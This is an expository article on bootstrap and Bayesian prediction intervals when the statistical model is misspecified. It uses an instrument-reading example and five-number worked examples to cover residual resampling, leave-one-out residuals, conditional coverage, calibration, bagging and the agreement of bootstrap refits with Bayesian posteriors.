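# Bootstrap and Bayesian prediction intervals when the model is wrong

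## What a prediction interval must account for

A prediction interval is a range built to contain one future observation with a stated probability, such as 95%. People use one when a single best guess is not enough to act on. In *pintervals*, Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) give the example of armed conflict, where someone allocating resources may care more about the chance that deaths exceed some threshold than about the expected number of deaths.

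An analyst usually builds a prediction interval from a statistical model, a family of probability distributions with one or more unknown parameters. Estimating the parameters from data always leaves some uncertainty about them, which the interval must account for. The bootstrap does this by refitting the model many times to resampled data. The Bayesian approach averages over a posterior, a probability distribution for the parameters given the data. The two methods give similar answers when the family contains the distribution that produced the data, but they can disagree when it does not.

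Suppose the manual for a laboratory instrument gives the standard deviation of its readings as 1, when the true figure is 1.5. An analyst takes 20 readings of a quantity whose true value is 0 and wants a 95% interval for the twenty-first. She trusts the manual, so her model is a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1, and she uses the readings only to estimate μ. *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models* (Fushiki, 2005) uses this set-up to compare the two approaches by simulation. The example is artificial, since anyone who computed the standard deviation of the 20 readings would usually notice the discrepancy, but it isolates the effect of one wrong assumption.

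### Noise, estimation error and model error

Even an analyst who knew the true distribution could not predict the next reading exactly, because readings scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. This scatter is called noise, and no amount of past data reduces it.

The analyst does not know the true mean either. She estimates it with the average of 20 readings, which will miss the true value, 0, by an amount that varies from sample to sample. This estimation error shrinks as data accumulate, because the variance of an average is the variance of one reading divided by the number of readings.

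Her model also fixes the standard deviation at 1, whatever value she picks for μ. More readings cannot correct this fault, which is called model error.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the standard formula for these parts when the forecaster issues a single number and pays the square of the miss. With Y the outcome and f̂(x) the fitted prediction at input x,

expected squared error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x)).

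Prediction error comes from noise, bias and estimation error. Bias is the gap between the true mean and what the fitted model would predict on average over many samples, and Shmueli attributes it to misspecifying the model. She shows that a wrong model can sometimes predict better than the correct one, because a simpler model may reduce the error from estimation variance by more than it adds through bias.

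When a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, the model error shows up in the bias term. In the instrument example the bias is zero, because the sample average is right on average, and no point prediction could do better with 20 readings. The model error affects only the width of the interval, which the squared error of a point prediction doesn't measure. Judging an interval requires a measure that takes in the whole predicted distribution.

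### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the mean of a population. A prediction interval is a range for an outcome that has yet to happen. The difference is easiest to see where the model is right. Take n readings from a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ the analyst knows correctly, and write x̄ for their average. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

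x̄ ± 1.96 σ/√n,

because σ/√n is the standard deviation of an average. The next reading brings its own scatter, independent of the error in x̄, so the variance of the gap between the two is σ² + σ²/n and the 95% prediction interval is

x̄ ± 1.96 σ√(1 + 1/n).

With 20 readings, the confidence interval has a half-width of 0.44σ and the prediction interval has a half-width of 2.01σ. With 2,000 readings, the half-widths fall to 0.04σ and 1.96σ. As readings accumulate, the confidence interval shrinks toward a single point, while the width of the prediction interval approaches a limit set by the noise.

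Readers easily confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) reports an experiment in which people who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for it, compared with people who saw 95% prediction intervals. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered randomised experiments and found the same confusion among experts too.

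The test of a prediction interval is its coverage. Suppose the analyst many times takes 20 fresh readings, computes an interval and then takes one more reading. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the extra reading falls inside the interval. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, call a method exact when its coverage equals the stated probability, and conservative when its coverage is at least that high. However, they calculate coverage under the assumed model, so a method can be exact by this definition and still miss its stated 95% coverage in a laboratory where the model is wrong.

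When predictions depend on an input, coverage also depends on whether it is averaged over all cases (average coverage) or measured at one input (local coverage). For example, intervals around a straight line fitted to a curve can contain 95% of all outcomes but be too narrow where the line is furthest from the curve and too wide where it is close to the curve.

### The bootstrap on five numbers

Estimation error is hard to measure because the analyst has only one data set and one average, but wants to know how much the average would vary across data sets she never drew. In *Bootstrap Methods*, the statistician Bradley Efron (1979) proposed a general answer in three steps, illustrated here with the numbers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, whose average is 4.

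1. Treat the data as if they were the whole population. Each of the five numbers gets probability one fifth.
2. Draw a new data set of the original size from that population, with replacement. This is a bootstrap sample. One draw might give 5, 1, 5, 4, 3, with 5 appearing twice and 7 missing. Another might give 7, 7, 3, 5, 4.
3. Recompute the quantity of interest on each bootstrap sample and see how far it lands from its value in the original data. The two samples above have averages of 3.6 and 5.2, so they miss the original average by −0.4 and +1.2. The spread of these misses over many bootstrap samples estimates the spread of the real misses, those between a sample average and the true mean.

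Drawing with replacement matters. Five draws without replacement would return the same five numbers every time, and the average would never move.

The bootstrap standard deviation of an average can be calculated without simulation. A single draw from the five numbers has variance (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4, so the average of five independent draws has variance 4/5 = 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89. The usual textbook estimate divides by 4 instead of 5 in the first step and gives exactly 1. The bootstrap figure is a little low because the analyst draws from the observed numbers and not from the distribution that produced them. Randahl and colleagues also note this tendency. At 20 observations the bootstrap figure is less than 3% below the textbook estimate.

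The bootstrap is most useful for more complicated quantities, which the analyst handles by simulation. Efron's main example was the sample median. The jackknife, an older technique that recomputes a statistic with one observation left out at a time, gives a variance for the median that does not converge to the right value as the sample grows, while the bootstrap variance does. Efron also tested the bootstrap on 200 simulated data sets of 13 normal observations each, using it to estimate a scaled measure of the median's typical error whose true value was 0.95. The estimates averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across data sets, so the method was close to right on average but could easily be off by a third on any one data set.

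When the quantity of interest is a fitted model, each bootstrap sample yields a refit, meaning the model fitted again to that sample.

### The posterior and the Bayesian predictive distribution

A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a probability distribution expressing what she believes about the parameter before seeing data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each parameter value by the probability of the data under that value, then rescaling so that the total is 1.

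Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads five times out of five, and its chance of heads, p, has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Five heads in a row have probability p⁵, so the posterior density is 6p⁵, which is concentrated near 1 but still allows lower values. Averaging p over this posterior gives a probability of 6/7 that the next toss is heads and 1/7 that it is tails.

The Bayesian predictive distribution is the average of the model's distributions for new data, weighted by the posterior for its parameters. Tian and colleagues trace it to Laplace, who derived it in 1774 in a problem about counts. A 95% Bayesian prediction interval for a numerical outcome runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of this distribution.

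The simpler alternative is the plug-in distribution, which is the model's distribution with the parameters set to their single best-fitting estimate. For the coin, that estimate is p = 1, so tails has probability zero after only five tosses. The plug-in method leaves out estimation error. Tian and colleagues report that its coverage is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/n even when the model is right, which is harmless with ample data but can be serious with little.

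### When no parameter value is right

In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a model correctly specified if some parameter value gives the distribution that produced the data, and misspecified otherwise. The instrument model is misspecified because its standard deviation is 1 for every value of μ, while the true standard deviation is 1.5. According to Jewson, misspecification is nearly universal in practice and causes more trouble than a badly chosen prior. The prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but more data generally cannot remove the effect of a wrong model.

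A misspecified model still contains a best distribution, but finding it requires a way to score distributions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the logarithmic loss, which is −log f(y) when the forecast gave the actual outcome y a probability (or density) of f(y). The less likely the outcome was under the forecast, the larger the loss. Kullback-Leibler loss is the expected extra logarithmic loss from predicting with a distribution other than the true one. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

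Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.75 when the coin is fair. The log loss is 0.288 if the coin lands heads and 1.386 if it lands tails, an average of 0.837. Forecasting the true probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 either way. The difference, 0.144 nats, is the Kullback-Leibler loss of the 0.75 forecast. The plug-in forecast that heads is certain does far worse, because its loss is infinite if the coin lands tails.

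The best-fitting parameter is the value whose distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler loss. For the instrument, the loss of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1 works out as

c + μ²/2,

where c depends only on the true and assumed standard deviations and is positive whenever they differ. The minimum is at μ = 0, so the best-fitting parameter is the true mean, and the analyst who finds it still pays c on every prediction. As data accumulate, the usual estimate converges to the best-fitting parameter, as Fushiki notes, and the posterior concentrates there too. For a straight line fitted to a curve, the best-fitting line also depends on which inputs turn up, because the loss is an average over inputs. Data gathered mostly at one end of the curve pull the line towards that end.

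### Three things called "bootstrap prediction"

The phrase has at least three meanings in the literature, each used for a different question. The five numbers above are enough to tell them apart.

An interval built from resampled errors predicts where the next observation will fall. *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* (2020) describes a typical method for regression, in which the analyst resamples the errors the fitted model made on its own data, refits the model, and records how far simulated new outcomes fall from the refitted predictions. For the five numbers, the errors are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, with variance 4. Refitting the average adds 0.8 to the variance, so the standard deviation of the simulated misses is √4.8, or 2.19.

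A bootstrap predictive distribution gives the probabilities to announce, given a model. Fushiki, Komaki and Aihara (2005), in *Nonparametric bootstrap prediction*, refit the model to many bootstrap samples and average the resulting plug-in distributions. If the model is normal with its standard deviation fixed at 1, as for the instrument, the variance is 1 from the model plus 0.8 from the refits, so the standard deviation is 1.34. The noise in this distribution comes from the model's assumption, whereas the interval from resampled errors takes it from the data.

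An ensemble is a collection of models whose predictions people combine or compare, and its spread is how much those predictions differ. The spread measures how much the fitted prediction would change with a different sample. For the five numbers, with one average per bootstrap sample, the spread is the 0.89 already computed. It includes estimation error but no noise.

Many mistakes with bootstrap and ensemble predictions come from confusing ensemble spread with a prediction interval, and the standard terms blur the two. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (Duma, Lamminpää and colleagues, 2025) lists a "naïve" bootstrap among the usual ways to get a prediction interval. This method refits the model to each bootstrap sample and takes the endpoints from the quantiles of the refitted predictions, so it measures only ensemble spread. Applied to the average of the five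 numbers, it gives a 95% range of about 2.2 to 5.8, which excludes two of the five, 1 and 7.

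## Building a prediction interval by resampling errors

The naïve range for the five numbers was too narrow because it measured estimation error and left out noise. To include noise, the analyst needs to know how far outcomes usually fall from the model's predictions. Her data provide some evidence of this in the residuals, which are the observed outcomes minus the model's fitted values. Stine (1985), in *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Regression*, resampled the residuals to build prediction intervals.

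### The residual bootstrap in six steps

Suppose the analyst has n pairs of an input x and an outcome y. She fits a straight line by least squares and wants a 95% interval for the outcome at a new input, x₀. *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, by Zhang and Politis, gives Stine's method in essentially this form:

1. Fit the line to the n observations and record the n residuals.
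2. Centre the residuals by subtracting their average, so that errors drawn from them average zero. (With an intercept in the model they already do.)
3. Simulate a new data set. Keep the n inputs as they are, and at each one add to the fitted value an error drawn with replacement from the centred residuals.
4. Refit the line to the simulated data.
5. Simulate the future outcome by taking the original line's value at x₀ and adding one more resampled error. Subtract the refitted line's prediction at x₀. The result is a simulated prediction error.
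6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times (Duma and colleagues use 1,000 repetitions). Find the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the simulated prediction errors and add them to the original line's prediction at x₀.

For the five numbers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, the model predicts their average, 4, and the residuals are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the draws in step 3 are 1, −3, 1, 0 and −1. The simulated data are then 5, 1, 5, 4 and 3, and the refitted average is 3.6. If the draw in step 5 is 3, the simulated future value is 7. The refitted average misses it by 3.4, of which 3 is noise and 0.4 is estimation error.

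The same split holds in general. Write f for the true line, f̂ for the fitted line and f̃ for a refitted one. The real prediction error is

Y₀ − f̂(x₀) = e₀ + [f(x₀) − f̂(x₀)],

where e₀ is the noise in the future outcome and the bracket is the estimation error. The simulated prediction error is

ẽ₀ + [f̂(x₀) − f̃(x₀)],

where ẽ₀ is the error drawn in step 5. That draw carries the noise, and the refit in step 4 carries the estimation error. The fitted line stands in for the true line, which is the bootstrap's usual substitution of the data for the population.

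### Leaving out the refits

An analyst could skip the refits and add the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the residuals to her prediction, but in a small sample the resulting interval typically covers too little because it ignores estimation error. Parrella and Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, explain that this shortcut is tempting because the estimation error in a correct linear model shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, although only in proportion to 1/√n.

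Wu and Politis (2024), in *Deep Limit Model-free Prediction in Regression*, use separate terms for these two standards. An interval is asymptotically valid if its coverage approaches the stated probability as n grows, and the shortcut's intervals are asymptotically valid when the model is right. An interval is pertinent, a term from earlier work by Politis, if it also captures estimation error. The residual bootstrap with refits is meant to be pertinent. Wang and Politis (2021), in *Model-free Bootstrap and Conformal Prediction in Regression*, extend the idea from straight-line regression to regression without an assumed formula. For time series, where today's outcome is an input to tomorrow's forecast, *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions* gives algorithms that capture both noise and estimation error.

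Refitting takes a lot of computation when the model is a neural network. Parrella and Wu forecast stock-market volatility with networks that take in the estimates of classical volatility models, and they fit each network once. To make up for the missing refits, they widen the interval according to how badly earlier intervals missed, an idea from conformal prediction. They tested this on simulated series of 250 days, with noise that had fatter tails than a normal distribution. For five-day forecasts at a stated 95%, intervals from the more accurate of their two hybrid models had 88.4% coverage when they drew future noise from a normal distribution, and 91.4% when they drew it from the model's scaled residuals. Adding the widening step brought coverage to 93.0%. Part of the original shortfall therefore came from assuming the wrong shape of noise, and resampling the residuals reduced it without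 any refits.

### Why fitted residuals are too small

Least squares chooses the line that minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so each observation pulls the line towards itself. Its residual is therefore usually smaller than the error the line would make on a fresh observation at the same input. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) warns that intervals built directly from fitted residuals can grossly undercover for this reason. If a model is flexible enough to pass through every data point, its residuals are all zero and the interval has no width.

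Leave-one-out residuals avoid the problem. The analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest and subtracts the prediction from the removed outcome. Without the 1, the numbers average 4.75, so the leave-one-out residual for the 1 is −3.75, compared with a fitted residual of −3. Repeating this for each number gives −3.75, −1.25, 0, 1.25 and 3.75.

With least squares, we can compute leave-one-out residuals without refitting the model, because each one equals r/(1 − h). Here r is the fitted residual and h is the observation's leverage, which is how much its fitted value rises when its outcome rises by one unit. For a simple average, h is 1/n. In a regression, the leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so they are large on average when the model has many coefficients relative to the number of observations.

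Resampling leave-one-out residuals makes the interval too wide, whereas resampling fitted residuals makes it too narrow. For the five numbers, the fitted residuals have variance 4, the leave-one-out residuals have variance 6.25, and the textbook estimate of the noise variance is 5. If 5 is right, the prediction error has variance 5 × (1 + 1/5) = 6. The residual bootstrap gives 4.8 with fitted residuals and 7.5 with leave-one-out residuals. The 7.5 is too high because each leave-one-out residual already includes estimation error from the fit to the other four numbers, and refitting the model to each bootstrap sample adds estimation error again.

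The double counting is slight when the model has few coefficients, but it grows as coefficients are added. The figures below give the approximate average coverage of a nominal 95% interval for 100 observations with normal noise and normal inputs. They ignore the extra scatter from estimating the ends of the interval.

| Errors resampled | Refits | 5 coefficients | 20 coefficients | 50 coefficients |
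|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted residuals | no | 94% | 88% | 67% |
| Fitted residuals | yes | 94% | 92% | 83% |
| Leave-one-out residuals | no | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Leave-one-out residuals | yes | 96% | 97% | 99% |

The residual bootstrap performs poorly in the right-hand column because it uses the residuals to estimate the distribution of the noise, and with 50 coefficients their variance is only half that of the noise. *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables* (2016) notes that earlier work on such models reached mainly negative conclusions about the residual bootstrap. It proposes building the interval from the quantiles of the leave-one-out residuals alone.

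Refitting is still useful because it widens the interval at inputs far from the bulk of the data, where lines fitted to different samples spread further apart. An interval built from the quantiles of a single set of residuals has the same width everywhere.

The analyst can also resample errors from data held back from the fit. In the simple version that Randahl and colleagues describe, she computes errors on this calibration set, resamples them and adds them to one point prediction. Because she did not use the held-back outcomes to fit the model, these errors include estimation error without any refit. However, holding data back leaves a smaller sample for the fit. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* also uses held-out points instead of training points to estimate the noise level for bootstrapped neural networks.

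### Twenty instrument readings

Suppose the analyst ignores the instrument's manual, with its standard deviation of 1 instead of 1.5, and applies the residual bootstrap to her 20 readings. Her model is an unknown average plus noise of unknown size. Let v be the average squared residual. The simulated prediction errors have variance v(1 + 1/20), and if their distribution is close to normal the interval is

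x̄ ± 1.96 √v √(1 + 1/20).

For normal readings with unknown standard deviation, the exact 95% interval is

x̄ ± 2.09 s √(1 + 1/20).

Here s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by 19 instead of 20. The multiplier 2.09 comes from the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal because s is an estimate. Since √v is 0.975 times s, the bootstrap interval in effect multiplies s by 1.91, while the exact interval multiplies it by 2.09. A t variable with 19 degrees of freedom falls within ±1.91 about 93% of the time, so the bootstrap interval's coverage is about 93%.

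That is a little short of 95%, but far better than she would get by trusting the manual. With the manual's standard deviation of 1, the interval is x̄ ± 1.96 √(1 + 1/20), and its coverage is 81% however many readings she takes. The bootstrap interval does better because it estimates the noise from the readings. Its coverage also improves with more data, to 94.8% at 200 readings. At 20 readings, using leave-one-out residuals would raise the coverage to about 94%.

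The 93% coverage depends on treating the simulated errors as normal. If the analyst instead reads the 2.5% and 97.5% points directly from her simulations, the ends of the interval land close to her lowest and highest readings, because she has only 20 residuals. A new reading falls between the lowest and highest of 20 earlier ones with probability 19/21, or 90.5%, whatever the distribution. The refits widen the interval slightly, which raises coverage to around 91%.

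When the noise is not normal, however, direct quantiles are the method's main advantage. Wu and Politis note that the textbook t interval then misses its stated coverage even with unlimited data. If the noise is uniform, for example, ±1.96 standard deviations extends beyond its whole range and covers 100%, when ±1.65 would be enough for 95%. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for single period regression forecasts* (2002) reports a small simulation in which the textbook formula performed poorly under several non-normal distributions and did worse as the sample size grew.

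Two kinds of bootstrap interval did substantially better in that simulation. One takes simple percentiles of the simulations. The other, percentile-t, divides each simulated prediction error by a standard deviation estimated from the same simulated data set, then multiplies the quantiles of these ratios by the standard deviation estimated from the original data. This allows for error in the estimated noise level, much as the t distribution does for normal readings.

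### Coverage for the data set in hand

All these coverage figures are averages over many possible data sets. An analyst has only one, and the probability that the next observation falls inside the interval built from it might be 93% or 97%. Zhang and Politis argue that this coverage, conditional on the data, is what a forecaster should care about, and they ask how often it reaches the stated level.

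In large samples, residual bootstrap intervals reach their nominal coverage in only about half of all data sets. In smaller samples, intervals built from leave-one-out residuals reach it more often than those built from fitted residuals.

The limit of 50% follows from the size of the errors involved. Let q₁ and q₂ be the true 2.5% and 97.5% points of the noise, and let g be its density. For large n,

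conditional coverage ≈ 0.95 + g(q₂) × (error in the upper end) − g(q₁) × (error in the lower end).

Because the sample is finite, each end of the interval has an error of order 1/√n that is approximately normal and centred on zero. Coverage rises if an end moves outwards and falls if it moves inwards. The refits widen the interval by only order 1/n, which is negligible by comparison. The gap between conditional coverage and 95%, multiplied by √n, therefore tends to a normal distribution centred on zero, so in the limit half of all data sets give an interval that covers less than 95%.

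The same comparison explains why fitted and leave-one-out residuals give different results in smaller samples. Fitted residuals are too small by an amount roughly proportional to the number of coefficients divided by n. When n is small, that bias can be as large as the random error and push the coverage of most intervals below 95%. Leave-one-out residuals tend to push coverage above 95%. If the number of coefficients stays fixed as n grows, the random error becomes much larger than the bias for both kinds of residual.

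Although conditional coverage falls below 95% in about half of data sets, the shortfall is usually small when the sample is large. For symmetric noise, conditional coverage typically differs from 95% by about 2.2 percentage points at n = 100 and about 0.5 points at n = 1,600. An analyst who wants more assurance can widen the interval, and Zhang and Politis propose an algorithm that also controls how often conditional coverage falls short. At n = 1,600, a rough calculation suggests that aiming for 95.9% would give at least 95% conditional coverage in about 19 out of 20 data sets.

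Not every interval has this limit. When the noise is normal and its variance is known, the share of data sets reaching the stated level is 68%. The analyst then needs to estimate only the mean, and an error in the mean shifts both ends of the interval in the same direction. What the interval loses on one side it gains on the other, to order 1/√n, and the smaller terms decide. Conditional coverage works out as

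0.95 + 0.115 × [1/n − (x̄ − μ)²/σ²],

which is at least 0.95 when x̄ lies within one standard error, σ/√n, of the true mean μ. That happens 68% of the time.

### Unequal noise

Step 3 of the residual bootstrap can assign any residual to any input. This makes sense only if the noise has the same distribution at every input, and often it doesn't. For instance, spending usually varies more among rich households than among poor ones. Two other ways of simulating data don't require this assumption.

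Resampling cases means drawing whole pairs (x, y) with replacement, as in the bootstrap samples of the five numbers, and refitting the model to them. Each outcome stays with its own input, so noisy regions remain noisy in the simulated data.

The wild bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed and pairs each one with its own residual, multiplied by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest choice for this number is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A large residual at x = 5 then stays at x = 5 but may change sign.

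*Bootstrapping Residuals for Linear Models with Heteroskedastic Errors Invites Trouble* (University of Virginia Library, 2024) uses simulation to compare how often 95% confidence intervals from residual and case resampling contain the true slope. Each data set had 250 observations with x between 1 and 5. When the standard deviation of the noise was 1 at x = 1 and 11.18 at x = 5, the intervals from residual resampling contained the true slope 92% of the time, and this coverage fell further as the noise became more unequal. Coverage with case resampling stayed close to 95% throughout.

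A hand calculation confirms the 92%. In that design the true variance of the slope is about 1.25 times what the pooled residuals imply, because the noisiest points sit at one end of the line, where points affect the slope most. A 95% interval built on the smaller variance extends only 1.76 true standard errors each way, so it covers the true slope 92% of the time.

This matters little for prediction intervals. With 250 observations and two coefficients, estimation error adds on average less than 1% to the variance of the noise, so even a sizeable mistake in estimating it hardly changes the width. The noise drawn in step 5 is the bigger problem. Resampling cases or using the wild bootstrap does not fix it, because neither scheme supplies an error for a new input, where the analyst has no residual. If she draws from the pooled residuals, she gets noise with the same distribution at every input.

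In a milder example, x is spread evenly from 1 to 5 and the noise has a standard deviation equal to x. The pooled residuals of a large sample give an interval of about ±6.7, but the correct interval is ±1.96 at x = 1 and ±9.8 at x = 5. The pooled interval covers 95% of cases overall, but nearly 100% at x = 1 and only 82% at x = 5.

A straight line fitted to a curve has the same problem even when the noise has the same spread at every input. Each residual is noise plus the gap between the curve and the line, and the gap depends on the input. Pooling the residuals spreads the gaps over all inputs, so they widen the interval by the same amount where the line fits well and where it fits badly. Resampling cases correctly estimates how much the best-fitting line would vary between samples, as the University of Virginia Library notes, but it doesn't change the gap.

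To give the noise a different size at each input, the analyst has to estimate how it varies. *Model-free model-fitting and predictive distributions* (Politis, 2013) proposes transforming the data into a simpler form before resampling. In the regression version that Wu and Politis describe, the analyst replaces each outcome with its position among outcomes at similar inputs, as a number between 0 and 1. An outcome higher than 90% of those at similar inputs becomes 0.9. These positions should have the same distribution at every input, so she can resample them without regard to input and then convert each one back into an outcome at x₀. The larger the noise at x₀, the farther a resampled 0.9 falls from the center of the outcomes there.

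The method needs enough nearby observations to estimate the distribution at each input, and these become scarce as the number of input variables grows. Wu and Politis therefore replace the averages over neighbours with a neural network.

### Calibrating a plug-in interval

An analyst who has a full probability model can correct for estimation error in another way. She keeps the plug-in interval and changes the probability at which she reads off its ends. Tian and colleagues set out this calibration bootstrap, which Beran proposed in 1990. For the upper end of a 95% interval it works as follows:

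1. Fit the model to the data, and simulate a new data set of size n from the fitted distribution.
2. Refit the model to the simulated data.
3. Simulate a future value from the distribution fitted to the original data.
4. Record u, the probability that the refitted distribution gives to values at or below the simulated future value.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, always simulating from the original fit, and find the 97.5% point of the recorded values of u.
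6. Use that probability in place of 97.5% when reading the upper end from the original plug-in distribution.

Without estimation error, the values of u would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their 97.5% point would be 0.975. Estimation error moves more of them towards 0 and 1, because the refitted distribution is usually off-centre or has the wrong width, so the 97.5% point rises above 0.975. Beran proved that, under regularity conditions, the method reduces the error in coverage from order 1/n to order 1/n², so doubling the sample cuts the error to about a quarter instead of about a half.

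For the 20 instrument readings, with both the mean and the standard deviation estimated, the plug-in interval is x̄ ± 1.96 √v and covers a new reading 92% of the time. Calibration replaces the 97.5% point of the fitted normal distribution with its 98.6% point. This gives x̄ ± 2.20 √v, which is the exact t interval and has 95% coverage.

The guarantee assumes that the model family is right, because steps 1 and 3 simulate from the fitted model. Suppose the analyst trusts the manual again and fixes the standard deviation at 1. Her simulated readings then have a standard deviation of 1, so she cannot tell from the simulation that real readings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Calibration widens the interval from ±1.96 to ±2.01, which correctly allows for the error in the average but raises coverage only from 80% to 81%.

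If she instead draws the simulated data and the simulated future value from her 20 actual readings, and changes nothing else, step 6 gives exactly the residual bootstrap interval. She can keep the wrong standard deviation of 1 in the model and still get this better interval, because the 1 cancels out when she converts u back into a reading.

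## Averaging predictions over bootstrap refits, and when this agrees with Bayes

The residual bootstrap and the calibration bootstrap use refits to correct an interval built around one fitted model. An analyst can also average the forecasts from the refits, which gives the bootstrap predictive distribution.

Write p(y; θ) for the probability or density that the model gives to an outcome y when its parameter is θ. The analyst refits the model to each bootstrap sample by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter value, θ*, that makes that sample most probable. With T refits, the bootstrap predictive distribution is

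p*(y) = (1/T) [p(y; θ*₁) + … + p(y; θ*_T)].

As T grows, this average approaches the expected value of p(y; θ*) over all possible bootstrap samples, which is the formal definition.

Suppose we model the five numbers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 as normal with a standard deviation of 2. The plug-in distribution has mean 4 and variance 4. The refitted means have variance 0.8, so the bootstrap predictive distribution has variance 4.8. The two distributions are close in the middle but differ in the tails. At 10, the plug-in density is 0.0022 and the averaged density is about 0.0043. The averaged distribution is outside the model, because every distribution in the model has variance 4.

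### From the parametric bootstrap to bagging

Harris proposed the method in 1989 using the parametric bootstrap, which simulates each new data set from the fitted model instead of resampling the data. The motive, as Kuboki explains in *Inferential Distributions for Non-Bayesian Predictive Fit* (1993), is that the plug-in distribution treats the estimated parameter as known, so it can seriously understate how widely outcomes scatter. Harris showed that in large samples his average has a smaller expected Kullback-Leibler loss than the plug-in distribution, for a class of one-parameter models that includes the Poisson.

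The same idea entered machine learning separately. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, refitted a prediction method to many bootstrap samples and averaged the predictions, or took a vote when the outcome was a category. He called this bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". It helps most with unstable methods, such as decision trees, where a small change in the data can change the fit a lot. On simulated data with three classes, a single tree misclassified 29.1% of cases, 10 bagged trees misclassified 21.8%, and 50 misclassified 19.3%. Going from 25 to 100 trees barely reduced the error.

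Bagging a numerical prediction averages only the predictions, and if the prediction is a sample average, this gives back the original average. Bagging probabilities is closer to what Harris did. Breiman also bagged probabilities, using the same simulated data, for which he could calculate the true class probabilities. The average error of the estimated probabilities fell from 0.189 for a single tree to 0.124 for 25 averaged trees.

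Fushiki, Komaki and Aihara connected Harris's method to Bayesian prediction in *On Parametric Bootstrapping and Bayesian Prediction* (2004). In 2005 they did the same analysis for samples drawn from the data, and identified the result as bagging applied to a whole predictive distribution. They found that the two versions agree up to terms smaller than 1/N. The parametric version did slightly better in their simulations, but resampling the data avoids having to simulate a complicated model.

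### Why refits and posterior draws agree

The agreement with Bayes is easiest to see for a normal mean. Suppose the instrument's manual gives the correct standard deviation σ, so the analyst only has to estimate μ from N readings.

With a flat prior on μ, the posterior is normal, centred at the sample average x̄, with variance σ²/N. Adding the noise in a new reading gives a Bayesian predictive distribution with centre x̄ and variance

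σ²(1 + 1/N).

In the parametric bootstrap, the analyst simulates N readings from a normal distribution with mean x̄ and standard deviation σ. Their average is also normal, with mean x̄ and variance σ²/N. The refits therefore have the same distribution as the posterior draws, and the two predictive distributions are identical.

If she resamples the readings instead, the refitted averages have variance v/N, where v is the average squared residual. The predictive variance is then σ² + v/N. With 20 readings, v is typically between 0.64σ² and 1.26σ², so the predictive variance is usually between 1.03σ² and 1.06σ², compared with 1.05σ² for the Bayesian prediction.

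For other models the agreement is only approximate. Let θ̂ be the estimate from the original data. If θ* is close to θ̂,

p(y; θ*) ≈ p(y; θ̂) + (θ* − θ̂) p′(y; θ̂) + ½(θ* − θ̂)² p″(y; θ̂),

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to θ. Averaging over refits leaves the plug-in distribution plus a correction that depends only on the average and variance of θ* − θ̂. Both are of order 1/N. The same expansion holds when θ* is a posterior draw, so the two predictive distributions share the same 1/N correction whenever refits and posterior draws have the same average and variance to that order. This is what agreement "to second order" means: the plug-in distribution is the first term, and the correction is the second.

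In large samples, bootstrap refits and posterior draws of θ have the same variance if the model is right. Let I be the average squared slope of the log loss with respect to θ, and J its average curvature, both at the best-fitting parameter. The refits have variance of about I/(J²N), because the estimate moves with the average slope of the N observations. The posterior draws have variance of about 1/(JN), because the posterior narrows as the total curvature grows. When the model is right, I equals J by a standard identity. For the normal mean, both equal 1/σ², so both variances are σ²/N. When the model is wrong, I and J generally differ, and so do the two predictive distributions.

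### The gain over the plug-in distribution

When the model is right, both averages predict better than the plug-in distribution because they include the σ²/N of variance that it leaves out. The plug-in 95% interval covers 94.4% of new readings when N is 20, and 92.6% when N is 5.

Kuboki gives a formula for the expected Kullback-Leibler loss of a normal forecast centred at x̄ with variance σ²(1 + c):

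½ [log(1 + c) + (1 + 1/N)/(1 + c) − 1].

The loss is smallest at c = 1/N, which is the Bayesian and parametric bootstrap value. The plug-in distribution has c = 0. The losses in nats are:

| Readings | One refit alone | Plug-in | Average over refits, or Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 0.0244 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.00500 | 0.00498 |

A single refit has twice the estimation error of the original fit because it adds resampling error to the error of the first estimate. Averaging the forecasts from many refits still gives a slightly better forecast than the original fit.

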